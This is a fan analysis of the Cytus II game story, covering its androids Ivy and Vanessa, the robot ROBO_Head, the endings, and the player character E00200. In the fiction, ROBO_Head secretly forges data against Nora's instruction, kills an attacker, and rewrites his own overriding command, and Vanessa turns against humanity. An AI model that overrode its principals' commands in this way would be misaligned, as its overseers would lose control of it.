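A drone shoots Cherry while she is stopping an attack on Kyuu Hou Kai, and she dies when a power cut shuts off her life support. Xenon kills Diego in revenge but feels no better. He also blames Ivy for the drones, and he and ConneR try to kill her. Ivy distrusts humans too much to explain herself until Xenon beats her in OS space. He spares her, and the two start work on a virus to use against Vanessa. Cytus Wiki describes the virus as a way to destroy Vanessa, but according to TV Tropes, Ivy still hopes to bring her back to humanity's side. Perhaps the virus is a fallback in case that fails.

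### Is Vanessa an uploaded human?

In the first *Cytus*, Vanessa is a robot with a dead woman's memories. Apple, however, introduces the Vanessa of *Cytus II* as an OPCI machine that "gained consciousness", and the accounts of her early life don't mention her receiving a human's memories.

The first game's storyline, and even the name Vanessa, originally appeared on the official website and not in the game, according to TV Tropes. This left room for confusion, and the sequel encourages players to connect the two characters. Nineteen of Ivy's songs come from the first game, and Æsir's tracks "CHAOS" and "V." reuse riffs from it.

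Some fans reconcile the games by treating their Vanessas as different people. The sequel's Vanessa takes her name from a serial number and looks nothing like the earlier one. The fans' best evidence is a guest chapter about the virtual YouTuber Kizuna AI, in which the first game's Vanessa appears separately, in human form. TV Tropes calls this a heavy implication "if not outright" confirmation, though the same page introduces the sequel's Vanessa as "apparently the central character of Cytus". The chapter is part of Rayark's own game, so it should count for more than the shared name. On this evidence, the Vanessa at the core of cyTus is a machine, and her mind originated in one.

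Unit 10 comes closer to an uploaded human. After killing the real Rin, she absorbed the girl's memories and took on her appearance and name. But Unit 10 had her own personality before that, and she knows what she did to Rin.

### ROBO_Head and his supreme command

ROBO_Head also develops beyond his programming, but does much less harm to other people. At five, Nora built Unit-01, the device that speaks for her. She built ROBO_Head, the second unit, after a customer attacked her for collapsing during a session with the Eye of Horus. His job was to deal with customers and protect her and Phoenix, the researcher who had raised her.

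When a rival gang demands Phoenix's research notes, Nora agrees and sends ROBO_Head the real data. He prints a false document instead. She never programmed him to do this, and he worries afterwards about whether it was right to lie. Later, when Nora is ill, he offers her music suited to recovery. She asks for "Jakarta PROGRESSION", his first composition. He objects that it is too lively for a patient, but she insists.

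ROBO_Head's loyalty can be dangerous. The forgery brings the gang back, and its ally Kim threatens to kill Nora. Lam, a member of the Mogura gang that controls her, aims at Kim. ROBO_Head senses only that Nora is in danger and strikes down both men, killing Lam. As they escape, Phoenix tells him that he was not designed to kill. Years later, during another attack, ROBO_Head discovers a gun in his arm, remembers what Phoenix said, and stops firing.

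Nora knows that Mogura will pursue them even in Node 08. At the station she shuts ROBO_Head down and rewrites his supreme command, the instruction that overrides all his others. He must now stop protecting her and never return to Node 03. She puts him on the train alone and stays behind to bargain for his safety. Her motive is generous, but she decides for him, as Noah did for PAFF.

Ivy had erased the memories of the festival's human guests, but ROBO_Head's files were only corrupted. He repairs them and reveals the mass memory loss to the public. TV Tropes suggests that Ivy, herself an android, hadn't allowed for a machine in the audience. As he searches further into his own past, an anonymous warning tells him that his freedom and "her safety" depend on an agreement. He works out that "she" is Nora, decides that she deserves the freedom she gave him, and overwrites the command.

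Nora tries to shut him down, and when that fails she has an assistant shoot him with a pulse pistol and drag him outside, where he stands at the door and waits. She is trying to protect him and her team from the Mogura gang, which then uses his return as an excuse to attack.

By Ilka's standard, ROBO_Head is freer than Vanessa because he can rewrite his deepest instruction. He uses that freedom to go back to a human, which Ilka would have found hard to understand. He is devoted to Nora much as Ivy is to Vanessa, but a single forged document troubles him, while Ivy invades thousands of minds for one friend.

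### Sisters or something more?

Ivy describes herself and Vanessa as being like sisters. Many fans see the relationship as romantic, and fan art of the pair is so common that TV Tropes jokes about how hard it is to avoid. The romantic reading is based mostly on Ivy's devotion. She refuses a place among the Blessed because accepting would mean Vanessa's death, and after centuries apart she creates a star, a festival and a false criminal to wake Vanessa.

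Ivy's own words support reading her and Vanessa as sisters, and their consecutive serial numbers make them something like siblings. Devotion on this scale doesn't settle whether the bond is sisterly, because Helena also sacrifices other people to keep a sister. But Ivy and Vanessa had to invent even their own names, so "sisters" may have been the nearest human word Ivy could find.

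## The player's place in the story, the endings and what fans make of them

For most of the game, the player only reads the story and plays songs. In the final battle, PAFF calls for help from someone she cannot see, and the player's response decides whether she lives. A later chapter identifies this person as E00200, a test subject in a coma.

### How the battle comes about

After first contacting Vanessa, Ivy looks for a way to get her out of the system that runs cyTus. She captures Noah and has him try to move Vanessa's memories into an empty Architect body. The operation is much like the one he performed on Kaori, but with machines instead of people. It fails, injuring Noah and wrecking the body. Ivy then sets up a firewall to keep Vanessa away from other devices, but that fails too.

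Meanwhile, the others are hunting Ivy. In Node 13, ConneR concludes that she is probably behind the drones. NEKO asks her fans to lend Xenon the chips that connect them to cyTus so that he can trace Ivy. An attack like the one on NEKO's stream hits the fans, and this time people die. According to TV Tropes, NEKO begs them to flee, but they refuse to abandon her.

Xenon probably spares Ivy next and works with her on the virus against Vanessa before A.R.C. agents shoot her. Cytus Wiki describes their work together, and TV Tropes describes the shooting. The shooting sets off the final battle, in which the group uses the virus, so Ivy must have helped make it before the agents found her.

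When the group meets Ivy at A.R.C., they learn that Vanessa is responsible for the chaos. Vanessa then takes over the weather system and uses extreme weather to spread a deadly disease, apparently the Ender Virus. Noah tries to disrupt her signals with an electric shock and electrocutes himself. TV Tropes notes that until these last moments, it is hard to tell whether he truly wants to repent.

Ivy goes into the Library to talk to Vanessa. Rin, the Architect who was once forced to kill the girl she served, has advised Ivy to speak calmly. Ivy is close to saving Vanessa when an A.R.C. squad arrives. One agent, Nate, suspects there is more to Ivy than his orders suggest and tries to negotiate. An unnamed colleague overrules him and opens fire, because their superiors want Ivy destroyed with no questions asked.

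Many players hate Nate for the shooting, and some wish they could kill him beforehand. This is somewhat unfair, as TV Tropes points out, because most of the blame belongs to the people who gave the order. They mistook Ivy for the source of the attack and destroyed the one person who might have ended it peacefully.

### PAFF's call and the three outcomes

With Ivy gone, PAFF, NEKO, Nora, Xenon, ConneR and ROBO_Head try to inject their virus into Vanessa through OS space. (This virus is a program, unlike the disease Vanessa is spreading.) PAFF has to carry it, but the load is too much for one mind. During the fight, ROBO_Head overloads his systems, and Nora loses her composure for the first time in the story. PAFF calls out for someone to share the burden.

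The battle is a song whose title is a distorted Roman numeral two. It is rated 14 on Chaos difficulty, one below "V.", the boss song from Ivy's chapter. TV Tropes lists it as an anticlimax and attributes most of its difficulty to its length.

If the player answers PAFF, they share the load and defeat Vanessa together. Once her anger has gone, Vanessa begs them to kill her so that she can be with Ivy again. PAFF cries over what she has to do. PAFF survives, returns to singing and accepts that she is both Aroma and Kaori. TV Tropes calls this the Good Ending. A scene after the credits shows Ivy's damaged body surrounded by other Architect units, which the same page describes as a hint that she is still alive in some form. If she is, Vanessa asked to die because she mistakenly believed Ivy was dead.

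If the player doesn't answer, PAFF carries the virus alone and dies. Her memories pass into Vanessa with the virus, and Vanessa remarks on how beautiful they are before she dies too. Ilka had once shown Vanessa and Ivy a projection of human violence, which horrified Vanessa. PAFF's memories show her a better side of people, so she comes closest to understanding them in the ending where the player does nothing to help. TV Tropes reports that in the epilogue Helena is alone with alcohol and pills, having lost her sister for a second time.

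In both of these endings, the player wakes in a hospital three months later. A.R.C. has decided to shut down the Library and be more open about its work. Joe has rebuilt his café. NEKO has given up game streaming for music and started a foundation for the victims. Xenon's sister Shannon has returned from OS space. Rin has left A.R.C. and passes as human. She lives with Sagar Thakker, captain of A.R.C.'s exploration team, though according to TV Tropes the epilogue leaves it unclear whether they are a couple.

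In the third outcome, the group fails to kill Vanessa. She releases the disease, and only PAFF and the player survive, because their bodies can live with it. Nora ought to survive too, since she was exposed as a baby. Vanessa keeps PAFF and the player in OS space forever and brings back a beautiful world with no other people in it. The player can then select only Vanessa and has to go back and fight the battle again, which makes her victory more of a failed attempt than a full ending.

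### Who is E00200?

Apple's *MAJOR UPDATE* presented version 3.0, released in March 2020, as the final chapter. Rayark added another revelation in version 4.0 in July 2021. According to TV Tropes, the player reaches it by raising Vanessa to level 50.

The new scene takes place in OS space before the player wakes in the hospital. The player has developed an ability called Object Analysis, which gives virtual form to things there, and accidentally uses it on PAFF and Vanessa. The two appear and start to talk. They know from the memories and logs stored in OS space that someone has been reading about their lives.

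That someone is E00200, whom a character named Violette put into a secret experiment with the Ender Virus. The experiment left E00200 immune but in a coma, and E00200's consciousness has wandered through OS space for about ten years. E00200 has developed the Eye of Horus and can watch people, read files, interfere with the network and move backward and forward in time, but has lost all memory and emotion because of the long stay.

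The ten years match the time since Rayark released the first *Cytus*, in January 2012. They also fit the story's calendar. A.R.C. excavated the Library in N.A. 693 and the battle takes place around the end of N.A. 702, so E00200 has been in OS space for about as long as A.R.C. has had the Library's technology.

PAFF and Vanessa tell the player that all three endings were simulations. They say the truth is that the player is inside the game because the player watched PAFF log in to iM. This poorly explains how a hospital patient got into OS space, which the experiment already accounts for. It makes more sense for the real person playing on a phone, whose part in the story did begin with that scene.

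The player's emotions then return and become a song, "Incyde", by YbeLL. Ivy used the same kind of conversion to take people's emotions without their consent, but here the player gets their own feelings back. When the song ends, PAFF returns to the question from the opening scene, "Who am I?", and the player can now respond. PAFF has spent the game trying to answer it for herself, but E00200, who has forgotten everything, is worse off than she ever was.

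### Is the player an uploaded mind?

E00200 has spent years in a computer network without the use of a body, but still has a living brain and eventually wakes up with it. This differs from mind uploading, in which the mind would run on the machine and no longer need the brain. The Eye of Horus lets PAFF and Nora perceive the network without their minds leaving their bodies. E00200 seems to have entered OS space in a similar way and been unable to get out.

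The lost memories and emotions make the case less clear. If E00200's mind never left the brain, it is odd that travelling through OS space erased so much of it, so perhaps part of it did move into the network. The obvious test would be whether E00200 could carry on in OS space after the body died, but the story leaves this unanswered. On the available evidence, E00200 is a patient who has been connected to a computer for a very long time, and at most a partial upload.

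Cherry is a better candidate. Her body dies, but TV Tropes takes version 2.8 to suggest that part of her mind ended up in cyberspace. Fans had been looking for ways she might have survived, and version 3.0 played on this hope with the false Cherry that Vanessa used to trap Xenon. If Vanessa did absorb what was left of her, the nearest thing to an upload in the main story was only a fragment that didn't last.

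TV Tropes goes further and describes the entire game as the comatose player's dream. This doesn't fit the logs, which record other people's experiences, or E00200's ability to interfere with the network those people use. The claim that the endings were simulations casts doubt on the battle, but it doesn't show that several years of other people's posts were a dream.

### Was someone always watching?

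*Fridge / Cytus II*, a TV Tropes page of fans' second thoughts about the plot, argues that the player was a character all along. It concedes that an invisible helper in the last battle seems to come out of nowhere, but points out that the player has followed the story through recordings archived in OS space, can like and share posts on iM, and has seen events in the plot disrupt the game's interface.

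Several details support it. Æsir's call interrupts the song menu, and when Vanessa turns violent, her picture changes so that she stares at the player with glowing red eyes. Before that, according to TV Tropes, she was looking into Ivy's camera. 洪, who had not seen the ending, counted the ability to like posts among the game's innovations because it let players interact with the story. After version 4.0, those likes can also count as E00200's actions on the network.

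*Storyline of Cytus 2* includes two more scenes that fit this reading, though it doesn't connect them with the player. Nora collapses while searching the network for Kaori at Hayato's request, and later mentions seeing a person there. In a guest chapter about the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, a malfunction leaves her lost in the network until an unknown person uploads her back into her host. E00200 could be the stranger in either scene, but Nora might have seen Vanessa, and Miku's rescuer could be someone else.

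One possible clue is the line "Can you hear me?", which appears under the game's title on Rayark's App Store page and would suit PAFF's call to the player. But the same line is at the top of Ivy's page on Cytus Wiki, and it would suit her attempts to reach Vanessa just as well.

The main objection is that all this is much easier to see in hindsight. Any story told through documents needs a reader, and plenty of games play tricks with their menus without making the player a character. Rayark also did not explain who the helper was until more than a year after the battle came out, so it could have written E00200 to fit what was already there. The player clearly has a place in the story by version 3.0, because PAFF calls for their help, but it is much less certain that Rayark already had a coma patient in mind in 2018.

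### The anonymous broadcast

The story later returns to Node 08, a few weeks after the disaster, which people now call the Architect Awakening Incident. This chapter probably belongs to version 5.0. Cytus Wiki lists "UTOPIA" and "Dystopia" as songs Ivy gained in that update, and those titles would suit a chapter about what should happen to the network.

Some citizens want to shut down A.R.C. and cyTus for good, while others want cyTus back. Vicky, a reporter for the *08 Daily*, is reporting live from a memorial to the victims when protesters interrupt her and use iM to expose A.R.C.'s darker side. Then an anonymous caller, identified only by a row of question marks, breaks into the broadcast. The same call reaches E00200 in OS space.

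The caller reminds everyone that the Ender Virus brought humanity down and that the Architects gave it a second chance. The caller argues that humans caused the latest chaos themselves and that it will happen again, because A.R.C. has found a way to restart cyTus with broken Architects. While viewers discuss this during the credits, E00200 receives the message "What will you choose..?"

The warning is hard to reconcile with the epilogue, in which A.R.C. gives up the Library and promises more openness. The broadcast happens weeks after the battle, and the epilogue is set three months after the battle, so A.R.C. may have abandoned the plan once the public knew about it. A.R.C. may also have lied about its change of heart, or the caller may be wrong.

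### Which ending is the true one?

The broadcast makes Vanessa's victory unlikely, because people are alive to argue about cyTus and have built a memorial to those who died. E00200 is still in OS space at this point, which is consistent with waking up in the hospital later.

It is harder to tell whether PAFF survived. She appears in the OS space scene from version 4.0, but so does Vanessa, who dies in both of the peaceful endings. TV Tropes calls the ending in which PAFF lives the Good Ending, but being the happiest ending doesn't make it the true one. The best argument for it is that PAFF's search for her identity reaches a conclusion there, while in the other peaceful ending she dies before she can live with her answer. But the broadcast concerns A.R.C. and the Architects and would make sense whether or not she lived.

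If PAFF and Vanessa are right about the simulations, none of the three endings happened quite as the player saw it. That would explain why the player can repeat the battle until it turns out differently. It might also explain how E00200 can travel forward in time, since OS space could be calculating what is likely to happen. But this PAFF and this Vanessa may not be reliable witnesses, because the player accidentally formed them from what was in OS space, and the victims at the memorial must have died in a real event.

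A bleaker possibility is that Vanessa actually won and dreamed the two peaceful endings. The broadcast would then have to be a dream too, and it would be strange for Vanessa to dream of A.R.C. planning to use broken Architects again. More probably, the battle took place and Vanessa lost, but whether PAFF survived is up to the player.

### The command to wake Ivy

At the end of the call, E00200 can accept or refuse one last contact. A player who accepts sees a simulation of Ivy and Vanessa living happily together after death, until the command "Wake Up. Ivy." cuts the signal. A player who refuses watches a memory recovery process finish. The same command then goes to Ivy's remains, and her hand begins to move.

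The recovered memories suggest that this is Ivy herself. According to TV Tropes, she used to make duplicates of her body, but these were more machine-like and existed only to follow her orders.

The caller's warning suggests that A.R.C. is the sender. A.R.C. would then be using Ivy as the new core of cyTus, the same position from which she tried to rescue Vanessa. But A.R.C. had just ordered Ivy's destruction, and she is a risky choice because she can override her own programming. A.R.C. also wouldn't need to wake her, since it ran cyTus on Vanessa while Vanessa was unconscious, and the network failed when she began to wake.

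Other Architects are at least as likely to be behind the command, given the units around Ivy's body after the credits. Ilka is an obvious suspect, since she wanted Ivy among her followers and her group once set out for Node 08, but nothing ties her directly to it. If Ivy wakes after the Good Ending, she will learn that Vanessa asked to die so that they could be together.
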